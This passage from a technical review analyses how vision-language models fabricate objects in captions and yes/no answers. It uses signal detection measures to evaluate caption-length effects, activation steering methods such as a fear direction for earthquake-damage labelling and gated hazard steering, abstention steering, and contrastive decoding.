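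This is the closest fit for captions. The vertical axis would show object recall and the horizontal axis fabricated objects per caption. The curve serves the same purpose as an ordinary ROC curve, but further assumptions are needed to get d′ from it. The horizontal axis has no upper limit, so the area under the whole curve has none either. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* therefore uses an alternative version whose horizontal axis shows the share of subjects with at least one false mark. CHAIR-s is almost the same quantity, but the epilepsy study counted false marks only in healthy subjects.

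A precision-recall curve also avoids counting absent objects, but precision again varies with the base rate. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the objects present and invents one object in every two captions. Its precision is 76% on images with two objects and 94% on images with ten. Free-response analysis would give the same point for both sets of images.

Precision should equal 1 − CHAIR-i, but papers may count repeated mentions differently. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues report a CHAIR-i of 14.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but a precision of 73.7% instead of the expected 85.4%. One likely explanation is that CHAIR-i counts every mention while precision counts each object once. Captions tend to mention real objects repeatedly, which would lower CHAIR-i without raising precision.

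### Caption length as a threshold

The simplest way to make a captioning model more cautious is to stop it early. Wang and colleagues cut AMBER captions off at different points and found that coverage and the share of captions with a fabrication both rose with length. Neither could have fallen, because adding words cannot remove an object already mentioned. If a model tends to start with the objects it has the most evidence for, the stopping point works roughly like a threshold on evidence.

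*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of early stopping separately from the rest of the method. The full method strengthens the image's influence on the logits and ends a caption when that influence becomes too weak. The results with and without the stopping rule are below.

| Model | Change in length | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall |
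|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | −11% | 46.2% → 41.0% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 79.4% → 77.3% |
| InstructBLIP | −11% | 53.2% → 47.4% | 14.0% → 13.4% | 74.6% → 72.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | −13% | 52.3% → 45.0% | 14.2% → 12.4% | 78.0% → 74.9% |

Stopping early lowered both fabrication and recall in all three models. On LLaVA-1.5, the full method lowered CHAIR-s by 7.8 points, and stopping early accounts for 5.2 of them. The other components lowered it by the remaining 2.6 points and raised recall slightly, which a stricter threshold could not do.

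In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) examined the role of length more closely. They looked for attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attend less to the image around invented objects, and switched off candidates one at a time to see how the probability of the invented words changed. They selected 32 of the model's 1,024 heads and trained a small adapter, a set of additional weights, that changes only these heads. During generation, they also lowered the logits of object words whenever the heads gave less than 8% of their attention to the image.

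On 400 photographs, the two changes together lowered CHAIR-s from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR-i from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the average caption shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. If each object counts once per caption, this means the model stopped mentioning slightly more than one real object for each fabricated one it removed. The ratio is lower if captions repeat real objects more often than fabricated ones.

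The adapter shortened the descriptions because it was trained to prefer human-written captions over the model's own captions containing fabrications, and the human captions are shorter. With the logit penalty alone, descriptions averaged 62.1 words. CHAIR-s fell to 31.0%, and the small drop in CHAIR-i, to 14.1%, could be due to chance. An adapter trained the same way on 32 randomly chosen heads did not reduce fabrication, so the choice of heads matters. This control does not show whether the chosen heads affect the visual information the model uses or the length of its descriptions.

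To test whether length explained the gain, Sandhu and colleagues gave both versions the same limits on the number of tokens.

| Token limit | Version | Average words | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Original | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 64 | Modified | 27.9 | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| 80 | Original | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 80 | Modified | 29.6 | 23.0% | 9.6% |
| 128 | Original | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% |
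| 128 | Modified | 43.7 | 21.5% | 9.2% |

The modified model fabricates less at every token limit, and its advantage in CHAIR-s grows from 23% to 58%. However, as Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge, captions produced under the same limit differ in length. The closest match in the table is between the original model at 64 tokens (49.5 words) and the modified model at 128 (43.7 words). In that comparison, the modified model's CHAIR-s is 23% lower, but its CHAIR-i is only 14% lower and falls within the original's 95% confidence interval. Much of the reported gain therefore seems to come from shorter captions. The test of token limits did not measure recall, which would show how many real objects each version mentions at similar lengths.

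Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also report caption lengths. Their method adds a fixed vector to the activations of one late layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only at tokens where the activations seem poorly tied to the image. The gate that selects these tokens opens more readily if the model was uncertain about the previous token, meaning that its probabilities were spread over many tokens (high entropy). They compare their method with a fixed-threshold gate and with VTI, an earlier method that steers every layer.

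| Method | Average words | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| VTI | 78.3 | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| Fixed gate | 88.4 | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Entropy gate | 87.6 | 29.0% | 13.6% |

VTI shortened the captions by almost a fifth and lowered CHAIR-s by 17 points, but the share of mentions that were false (CHAIR-i) did not fall. Alvi and colleagues conclude that a method can lower CHAIR-s by describing less, and they cite the entropy gate's lower CHAIR-i as evidence that its improvement does not come only from describing less.

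The entropy gate lowered CHAIR-s by 45% but CHAIR-i by only 11%, with captions 9% shorter. If each object mention were independently true or false, these results would imply about 4.5 mentions per unsteered caption and about 2.3 per steered caption. Either the steered captions mention far fewer objects while staying almost as long, or the fabrications have become concentrated in fewer captions. Measuring recall would help settle this, and Alvi and colleagues suggest that future evaluations measure coverage. In their street-scene example, the unsteered caption mentions a frisbee that isn't there and a bus that CHAIR did not flag as false. The steered caption mentions neither.

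The same steering had a different effect on yes/no questions. On POPE's adversarial split, the hit rate rose from 78.7% to 83.2%, and the false-alarm rate, inferred from the accuracy figures, rose from 12.2% to 16.2%. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.95, so the only change was a greater tendency to say yes. Steering can therefore make a model more likely to answer yes while reducing fabrications in its captions, so POPE results cannot replace a caption test.

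### Why fabrication grows as a caption gets longer

The original model's CHAIR-i rises from 10.7% to 17.9% across the three token limits. Unlike CHAIR-s, this measure does not have to rise with length, so later mentions must be less reliable. If the model mentions objects at a steady rate per word, about 28% of the mentions added between the 64-token and 128-token limits were fabricated, compared with 11% of earlier mentions. Wang and colleagues also found on AMBER that fabrications cluster in the middle and later parts of captions.

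One explanation is that one error leads to another, so that a model that has invented a sink is more likely to mention a tap. Wang, Shen and colleagues also show an example in which the image's influence on object words declines as the caption grows.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the model starts to invent details when it runs out of things it can recognise, because it is still trying to complete the description without repeating itself. In their account, length itself is not the cause. They tested this by cropping photographs to about a third of their area and, in a separate experiment, by putting two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asking for other details. Fabrications came earlier in the caption in both experiments, and earlier still when the prompt contained more description. Errors accumulating in the caption cannot easily explain the effect of cropping.

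Their account also fits the detection framework. Each real object the model mentions leaves one fewer to find, so the base rate of real objects among the remaining candidates falls. Even if the model's sensitivity and criterion stayed the same, a larger share of its later mentions would be false.

A method can reduce fabrication without shortening the text. For each image, Zheng and colleagues collected objects that the model was likely to fabricate and made them less probable during generation. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-s fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while length changed by less than 1% and recall went from 80.3% to 80.1%.

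The statements in a caption are not independent trials, since they share an image and each one follows from the text before it. Fabrications also recur across captions of the same image. When Zheng and colleagues prompted models to describe each image in five different ways, only about 30% of the fabrications were objects that appeared in just one response. Running more prompts on the same images therefore adds less information than it seems to.

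Correlation between mentions in the same caption affects the error bars on CHAIR-i. If each caption has m mentions with correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent mentions. With ten mentions and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, so 4,000 mentions carry about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. Sandhu and colleagues account for this by resampling whole images to calculate their confidence intervals.

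### What object counts miss

CHAIR and AMBER's caption scores check only whether objects exist. A caption that describes a red car as blue, or a cup on the table as being on the floor, can still get a perfect score. AMBER tests attributes and relations only with yes/no questions, because Wang and colleagues could not rely on free descriptions to mention them. GPT-4V, the best model in their 2023 tests, correctly answered 90% of the questions about absent objects, 84% of those about relations and 80% of those about attributes. Scores that check only objects may therefore miss the kinds of error models make more often.

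Object counts also give every object the same weight, so leaving out a knife in someone's hand lowers recall as much as leaving out a chair in the background. Murlidaran and Eckstein avoid this by counting only the objects that matter to the scene, but somebody has to decide which ones matter.

Gaps in the annotations can also make CHAIR count a real object as fabricated, such as a cup that a caption correctly mentions but the annotators overlooked. CHAIR does not count objects outside its vocabulary, whether they are real or invented. Its word matching can also mistake other uses of a word for objects. Wang and colleagues give the examples of "orange" used as a colour and "water" in "water bottle".

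Some evaluators ask a language model to judge the caption instead of using object lists. This can cover attributes and relations, but judges tend to favour longer and fuller answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), in which the data-curation company DatologyAI evaluates its own models, reviews earlier evidence of this bias in text-only chat and in judges of multimodal models. A judge with this bias would mark down a steering method for shortening captions even if the method removed only false content. It would also reward a liberal model for inventing plausible details.

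Even an accurate judge can favour long captions if it only checks coverage. DatologyAI used two caption tests. In the coverage test, the judge checks whether the caption mentions a given object. In the accuracy test, it checks the caption's claims against human descriptions. Qwen3.5-2B, which writes long answers, scored 13 percentage points higher than DatologyAI's model of similar size on coverage but 10 points lower on accuracy.

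The choice of scorer can even reverse a model's ranking. DatologyAI scored the captions of 14 models for precision in two ways: by counting the words that also appear in human descriptions, and by having a language model judge check each factual claim against those descriptions. Qwen3.5-4B ranked last by word overlap (31%) and first by the judge (88%). Its captions averaged about 5,200 characters and included planning notes such as "identify the main subject", which the word count treated as unsupported content and the judge ignored. Because the judge did not have the image, it could still count a true detail as false if nobody had described it.

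These results also show that a caption's length in words or characters is a poor measure of how much it asserts. DatologyAI compared two models that differed only in their training data. One model's captions were 59% shorter and averaged 1.98 fabricated claims instead of 2.45, a reduction the company attributes to brevity. But precision was 83.3% for the shorter captions and 81.5% for the longer ones, which implies roughly 12 and 13 checkable claims per caption. The shorter captions therefore made almost as many claims as the longer ones and contained about twice as many fabrications per character.

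## Steering through the model's internal activations

*CAST* and the entropy gate of Alvi and colleagues both add a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers call this activation steering.

### From contrasting examples to a direction

The usual recipe has three steps. The researcher first collects two sets of inputs that differ in the property to be controlled, such as frightening and neutral photographs. The next step is to run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

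v = mean(h for set 1) − mean(h for set 2)

The last step is to replace h with h + αv at the same layer whenever the model handles a new input.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a widely used open model, h and v are each lists of 3,584 numbers. Averaging over a set of photographs cancels most of what is specific to any one of them and keeps what they have in common. It also keeps any accidental difference between the sets, so if the frightening photographs are darker, v will partly represent darkness.

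The exact choice of examples may matter little. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested contrasts between unrelated things, such as people and a panda, and between similar things, such as a runner and a swimmer. The share of captions with a fabricated object was 31.2% with the unrelated contrasts and 30.8% with the similar ones.

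The researcher also has to choose which token's activations to read. In the FearCaut-Qwen study, Zhou trained a simple classifier to recognise one of four emotions from the activations. At the first token of the answer, the classifier was 66% accurate even at the lowest layer, because that token already contained the answer. At the last token of the prompt, its accuracy rose from 25% (chance) at the lowest layer to 71% at layer 22. Zhou therefore used the last prompt token.

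The choice of layer can determine whether steering works. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) steers a range of layers in LLaVA-1.5 and got the best results when the range started at layer 12. Starting at layer 16 or 20 lowered F1 on POPE's adversarial split by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Starting at layer 0 lowered it to 59%, which is worse than always answering yes. The best layer also differs between models, so *Revis* (2026), another steering method, searches for it on calibration data.

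The strength α can be interpreted only if its unit is known. Zhou set one unit equal to the length of v, the average difference in activations between a frightening and a neutral scene. In the layers used, v was 33 to 59 long, while the average length of the activations was 244 to 391. If one unit had been the length of an activation, a strength of 1 would have moved the activations by about seven times the average difference between the scenes. Other papers use other units, so a strength of 1.4 in one paper cannot be compared with a strength of 5 in another.

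### Why a fixed push tends to move the criterion

Suppose that the layers above the steered one simply computed a weighted sum, w · h + b, and that the model answered yes whenever this score was above zero. Steering would change the score to

w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v)

The added term, α(w · v), is the same for every image, so it would shift the curves for present and absent objects by the same amount. This is equivalent to moving the threshold by that amount in the opposite direction, which would change the criterion but not d′.

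A real decoder is not a weighted sum, so adding the same vector can affect two images differently and can raise or lower sensitivity. But the calculation gives a reason to expect a fixed vector to shift mainly the criterion, and the best evidence from text models supports this.

That evidence comes from FLIPACT, a question set that Dong and colleagues built to study when language models choose to act. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is wise. They trained a classifier to predict a model's own yes-or-no answer from its activations, and used the classifier's weights as the steering direction. They tried the direction on 600 examples from the tool-calling test described earlier.

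The criterion moved towards calling the tool in all five models, by 0.52 in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 0.03 to 0.19 in the other four. Changes in accuracy ranged from −3.8 to +0.5 points. Sensitivity stayed roughly constant, partly because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. When they extended the test to sixteen models, only eleven moved significantly towards acting, and only four passed both control tests.

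A follow-up experiment by Dong and colleagues is more convincing. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the shift became part of the weights, and tested them on six other benchmarks. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 model-benchmark pairs they scored. The area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where they could measure it, so unequal curve widths cannot explain the result.

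If steering only adds a constant to the score, adding a constant to the answer's logit should work equally well. Dong and colleagues found that it did in 19 of the 20 combinations where they compared the two. A shift in criterion also helps only a model that is initially biased in the opposite direction. Steering towards action lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations. When Dong and colleagues used fifty labelled examples to choose the sign and strength of the steering, it lowered accuracy in only one.

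### A fear direction for earthquake damage

FearCaut-Qwen applies the idea to a vision-language model that warned of danger too rarely. The task is to inspect photographs of a building after an earthquake and label the building green (safe to enter), yellow (restricted) or red (unsafe). Zhou used Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, the model writes a structured description of the damage. In the second, it receives that description along with similar past cases and inspection rules, and the program picks the label that the model gives the highest probability.

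The unsteered model flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings, but every building it flagged was unsafe. Its d′ was 1.521 and its criterion was +1.354, a strong bias against calling a building unsafe, which an engineer would consider reckless. Giving the second stage the correct description of each building raised d′ to 2.42, but the criterion was still +0.91, so better perception alone would not have removed the bias.

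Psychologists have found that fear makes people judge risks as higher. Zhou asked whether a fear direction, v, would have a similar effect on the model, and derived it from 211 frightening and 211 neutral photographs unrelated to earthquakes. To keep v from simply detecting rubble, Zhou first removed images of disasters, damaged buildings and similar scenes, which eliminated 45% of the frightening candidates. Zhou then added v to layers 22 to 24 at a strength of 0.5 in both stages.

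This raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. The criterion fell by 1.515, to −0.161, and d′ fell by 0.493, to 1.028. The published rates imply the following counts for the 37 unsafe buildings and the 28 others.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
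| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |
| Unsteered, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The controls support the claim that the vector's direction matters. A random vector of the same length raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged by 5.4 percentage points, and a happiness vector built in the same way raised it by 2.7. Neither change was statistically significant. But Zhou tried only one random vector at this strength. A sadness vector made the model unusable at every strength tested, so the effect could come from unpleasant scenes in general rather than from fear.

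A sample of 65 buildings is enough to show that detections rose substantially (the 95% interval for the increase runs from 31 to 67 points), but not that d′ changed. Because the unsteered model had no false alarms, its d′ depends on the correction for rates of zero. One false alarm would have lowered it from 1.52 to 1.03, enough to account for the entire apparent loss from steering. Any model that never flags a building gets a d′ of −0.11 on this test, however well it can discriminate, so the result of subtracting the fear direction is not evidence of the large loss of discrimination that Zhou infers from it.

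The last row of the table tests an alternative to steering, which is to leave the activations alone and lower the probability for red at which a building is flagged. Zhou lowered that threshold until the unsteered model flagged 38 buildings, the same number as the steered one. The unsteered model's d′ was 0.53, against 1.03 with steering, and Zhou concludes that steering is the less damaging way to reach a given criterion. The steered model flagged three more unsafe buildings and raised three fewer false alarms. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

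Zhou also steered each stage separately. Steering only while the model described the photographs produced 94% of the effect, and steering only while it chose a label produced 6%. The vector therefore changed the labels mostly by changing what the model wrote about the buildings. Adding the fear direction raised the average severity score, but subtracting it raised the score almost as much while moving the labels the opposite way, so the descriptions did not simply become more alarming. A shift in c describes only the change in the final decisions, and the rest of the model's output may also have changed.

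### Removing false alarms without losing true ones

On construction sites, a model can have the opposite problem and report too many hazards. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, edited 355 photographs so that the same worker appeared once near an excavator and once well away from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a hazard in 84.5% of the near images and 74.1% of the far ones (d′ = 0.37, c = −0.83). With the worker removed, it reported a hazard in only 11% of the scenes. Its answers depended mostly on whether a worker and an excavator appeared together, much as other models infer a sink from a toilet.

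Yet the model's activations distinguished near from far images better than its answers did. A classifier applied to layer 21 had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the model's hazard score. These values convert to sensitivities of 1.32 and 0.67 using the formula √2 × z(AUC).

Zhou first tried the standard method of subtracting a direction from the activations. The direction was the average activation for false alarms minus the average for far images that the model had correctly called safe. On 330 pairs of images, subtracting it changed the hit rate and false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point each, even though the activations contained enough information for a classifier to tell false alarms from correct answers fairly well (AUC 0.80). Switching off eight attention heads reduced false alarms by 15 points but also reduced hits by 10 points, which raising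 the threshold would have done too.

The calculation with the weighted sum shows what is missing. To separate the two curves, the push has to depend on the image. Let g(x) be a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the push, and let k be the change in score that a full push produces. The distance between the means of the two curves then changes by

k × (average g for hazards − average g for safe scenes)

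When k is negative, the push discourages alarms, so the distance grows if the gate opens more often for safe scenes. Zhou built such a gate from the layer-21 classifier. It opened only when the classifier gave a probability below 25% that the worker was near. The vector came from a search for a direction that predicted the hazard score on far images but was only weakly related to the score on near ones.

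| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 85.6% | 78.3% | 0.28 | −0.92 |
| Unsteered, higher threshold | 77.5% | 64.5% | 0.38 | −0.56 |
| Steered on every image | 57.4% | 29.9% | 0.71 | +0.17 |
| Steered when the gate opens | 77.5% | 42.5% | 0.94 | −0.28 |

At the same hit rate, the gated version's false-alarm rate was 22 points lower than with a higher threshold alone. Steering every image gave roughly what Zhou could get by moving the threshold, even though its d′ was 0.43 higher than the unsteered model's. This is the problem with unequal widths again. The first two rows use the same scores with different thresholds, and they imply a z-ROC slope of about 0.75. For this vision-language model, at least, raising the threshold inflates d′, so comparing d′ before and after steering would have wrongly shown that steering every image was an improvement.

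The gain from gating comes from the classifier, which was trained on labelled pairs to distinguish near from far. Using the classifier's predictions directly gives a balanced accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 67.5% for gated steering. The classifier also failed on unedited photographs, where its AUC was 0.52. On a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, steering changed no answers. That model reported a hazard in every image, with an average score on far images about eight logits above the threshold, and steering was too weak to overcome that margin.

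### Steering towards abstention

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that needs no separate classifier at the time of use. The method is meant to make LLaVA-1.6, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, choose the option "Unanswerable" when an image does not support any answer.

Hasanov and colleagues built the steering direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 32,768. They gave the model 5,000 answerable multiple-choice questions and 20,000 that they had made unanswerable, for instance by pairing a question with the wrong image. They then picked the three features most active when the model correctly abstained and the three most active when it answered correctly. Steering adds the first three and subtracts the other three, but only while the model reads the prompt.

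The gate depends on u, the average activity of the abstention features for the current input:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − τ)/T))

The threshold τ is halfway between the average u of unanswerable examples and the average u of answerable ones, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. An unanswerable example with average u is therefore 2T above the threshold and receives 88% of the full push, while an answerable one with average u receives 12%.

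Hasanov and colleagues tested steering strengths from 1 to 7 on two benchmarks. UNK-VQA mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and its main score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two kinds. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable one and gives credit only when the model gets both right. The last column below shows the average across MM-UPD's three parts.

| Strength | UNK-VQA, answerable | UNK-VQA, unanswerable | UNK-VQA, harmonic mean | MM-UPD, both right |
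|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 36.9% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 41.9% | 37.7% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 33.4% | 44.8% | 38.3% | 43.4% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% | 38.9% |
| 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

As steering strength rises, accuracy falls on answerable questions and rises on unanswerable ones. On UNK-VQA, accuracy on unanswerable questions rises by almost three points for each point lost on answerable ones up to strength 5, and by about two beyond that. The best strength is 5 on UNK-VQA and 2 on MM-UPD. The choice hardly matters on UNK-VQA, where the harmonic means from strength 3 to 7 all lie within the 95% interval for the best one, but on MM-UPD strength 5 loses nearly all the benefit and strength 7 is worse than no steering. The two sweeps also steer different layers, 24 and 16, so part of the difference may come from the layer rather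 than the benchmark.

It is less clear that the internal features are necessary. Adding 2 to the logit of the "Unanswerable" option gives accuracies of 29.4% and 53.8% on UNK-VQA, almost the same as steering at strength 7. Steering does better at milder settings, with 31.5% and 50.3% at strength 5, compared with 31.2% and 43.3% for a logit bias of 1. The main comparison in *Dr. No* uses the bias of 1, which has a harmonic mean of 36.3%, compared with 38.7% for steering. The gap would be smaller with a bias of 2, which has a harmonic mean of 38.0%.

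Rewording the option has a similar effect to steering. When Hasanov and colleagues replaced "Unanswerable" with "The image does not provide enough information", the unsteered model had accuracies of 32.9% and 46.1%, close to what steering at strength 3 achieves with the original wording. With the new wording, steering lowered the harmonic mean from 38.4% to 36.4%, calculated from the accuracies they report. They report an improvement instead, but their printed means do not match their accuracies.

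On UNK-VQA, a written instruction to abstain when in doubt made the model abstain far too often, and accuracy on answerable questions dropped to 6.1%. On MM-UPD, however, the instruction alone scored 46.8%, compared with 44.4% for steering alone and 49.2% for both together.

The benefit also depends on why a question has no answer. Steering worked best when the question did not fit the image. It got 57.6% of pairs right, compared with 54.9% for the best method that rejects low-confidence answers. When the question was reasonable but the correct option was missing, steering got 30.2% right and rejecting low-confidence answers got 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single direction controls abstention.

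### Entangled directions in captions

In a caption, a steering vector can change how the model writes as well as what it asserts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, trace this to how researchers usually build the vector. Many methods compare activations for an image with those for a noisy or partly masked copy. Damaging an image makes a model rely more on guesses about which objects go together, but it changes other things too:

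v = (part related to fabrication) + (part related to everything else)

They call such a direction entangled, and they studied the consequences in two earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5. VTI, the method that shortened captions in the tests by Alvi and colleagues, narrowed the gap between the logit of the end-of-text token and the highest logit among the other tokens, so captions stopped earlier. Nullu, which is meant to remove the part of the activations linked to hallucination, did not change caption length but made rare words more frequent.

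The paper's method, MESA, is designed to isolate the first part of v. A small network learns to alter the image's tokens so that the model's predictions resemble those it makes from damaged images. A second training objective keeps the probabilities of all but the most likely words close to their original values. MESA then finds the main direction in which the normal and altered activations differ across many images, and adds that direction at every layer as the model generates text.

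The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on 1,000 photographs. The last column is an estimate from the published rates, assuming each object counts once per caption.

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall | Average length | Real objects lost per fabricated object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 | – |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 | 1.5 |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 | 3.2 |
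| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 | 0.4 |

MESA removed the most fabrications and lost the fewest real objects. On an older model, Qwen-VL, it lowered CHAIR-s from 38.7% to 29.0% with no change in recall. On AMBER, Zhang and colleagues found that coverage fell from 50.9% to 50.4% with MESA, compared with 47.6% with VTI. In experiments by Wang, Shen and colleagues, stopping early reduced recall by about as much but reduced fabrication much less, so caution alone is unlikely to explain these results.

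The entanglement explanation has weaker support. Without the second training objective, recall was higher (79.3%) and captions were longer, but CHAIR-s fell only to 46.4%. If that objective protected the rest of the model's behaviour, removing it should have lowered recall. The objective seems to help remove fabrications rather than preserve coverage.

The yes/no results are also hard to interpret. On POPE's adversarial split, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that MESA raised d′ from 1.56 to 1.93. Chan and colleagues and Jayakumar and Thilak measured values at least as high without steering, so the gain may only make up for a weak baseline. On the random split, the unsteered model's reported accuracy of 85.5% and F1 of 88.8% are impossible on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, because they would require a hit rate above 100%.

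### Too much strength

Steering too strongly can increase fabrication or reduce recall. In *Revis*, CHAIR-s fell to 25% at a strength of 1.6, then rose to 29% at higher strengths. MESA's fabrication scores were still falling at 1.6 on its own scale, but recall dropped sharply, so Zhang and colleagues chose 1.4. At high enough strengths, the text also breaks down. Some settings of *Revis* produced endless repetition, and in the FearCaut-Qwen study several strong vectors made 75% to 89% of the building descriptions run on until they reached the length limit.

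A likely reason is that the upper layers have learned to process activations within a certain range, and strong steering moves the activations outside it. How much steering a model can tolerate depends on the layer. When Hasanov and colleagues steered with ordinary activations instead of sparse features, accuracy on UNK-VQA's answerable questions was 27.3% with strength 5 at layer 24. The same strength at layer 16 reduced it to 0.1%, because the model chose "Unanswerable" almost every time.

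A broken model can still score well on a one-sided measure. That version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 99.5% on the unanswerable questions. A sadness vector made Qwen2.5-VL call nearly every photograph sad, which would count as complete success if the only goal were to detect sadness. Zhou guarded against this by rejecting any steering strength that cut balanced accuracy on the emotion task below 85% of its original value, or that made one answer account for more than 80% of responses. The rule excluded fear vectors at strengths of 1 and 2, so the building experiment used 0.5. For captions, requiring a minimum level of object recall could guard against the same problem.

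## Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding steers a model by changing its logits rather than its activations. At each step, the program runs the model once on the real input and once on a degraded input chosen to encourage fabrication, then pushes the logits away from those of the degraded run. The idea comes from text-only models, where *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) scores each plausible token by how much more probable it is under a strong "expert" model than under a weak "amateur" one. The vision-language versions use the same model for both runs and degrade its input in one of them.

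### Subtracting a second run

For each token, the new logit is

new = (1 + α) × real − α × degraded = real + α × (real − degraded)

Here α is the steering strength, usually 1. There are three common variants, which differ in how they degrade the input.

Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to a copy of the image and subtracts the model's predictions for the noisy copy from its predictions for the original. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) motivate the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* with a picture of a black banana. As they added noise, "black" became less probable and "yellow" and "green" became more probable. When noise obscures the image, the model relies more on what is typical of the object, so the subtraction should remove this bias and leave what the image contributes.

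Instruction contrastive decoding leaves the image unchanged and adds a misleading role before the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector". *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that such prefixes made a model invent more of the objects that usually appear with those in the image.

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, argue that both disturbances are too crude, because noise over the whole image can also change the score of the correct word. Their variant leaves the image and the prompt intact. After an early decoder layer, the second run keeps only the 10% of image tokens that receive the least attention. This is also faster than visual contrastive decoding. On one POPE test, self-introspective decoding took 668 seconds and visual contrastive decoding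 904, compared with 494 for ordinary decoding.

Subtraction can promote an absurd token because it scores very low in the degraded run. All three variants therefore apply a plausibility cut-off, which keeps only tokens whose probability under the real input is at least β times that of the most probable token. With the usual β of 0.1, the less likely answer to a yes/no question is excluded if its logit is more than ln 10 (about 2.3) below the other answer's.

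Suppose a model shown the bathroom photograph gives "yes, there is a sink" a logit of 3.0 and "no" a logit of 2.5. The degraded run gives 4.0 and 2.0. With α = 1, the new logits are 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 for yes and 2 × 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.0 for no, so the model no longer fabricates the sink. The answer depends only on the margin, which is the yes logit minus the no logit. The other two rows of this invented example show what happens if the degraded run gives no the higher logit.

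| Object | Real margin | Degraded margin | Shift | New margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink (absent) | +0.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | Removes a fabrication |
| Toothbrush (present) | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | Removes an omission |
| Bathtub (absent) | −0.8 | −2.8 | +2.0 | +1.2 | Adds a fabrication |

### When a shift adds sensitivity

In signal detection terms, the margin is the model's evidence, with a threshold at zero. Adding the same shift to every question would move the criterion but not change d′, as with a fixed steering vector. The shift raises d′ only if it is higher on average for present objects than for absent ones.

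Even that is not enough. Suppose the degraded margin is simply half the real one plus a constant a. With α = 1, the new margin is

2m − (0.5m + a) = 1.5m − a

where m is the real margin. Present objects tend to have higher margins, so they get a larger push. But the subtraction has only stretched the scale. The curves are 50% further apart and 50% wider, the questions keep their order, and d′ is the same as before. A real gain requires the degraded run to tell the program something about the object that the real margin does not already contain.

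### Where the POPE gains come from

Leng and colleagues reported improvements of up to 7.4 F1 points on POPE. Their baseline used direct sampling, but an appendix gives results for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The rates below follow from their precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random split.

| Decoding | Contrast | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
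| Sampling | No | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% | 2.14 | +0.47 |
| Sampling | Yes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 7.8% | 2.38 | +0.23 |
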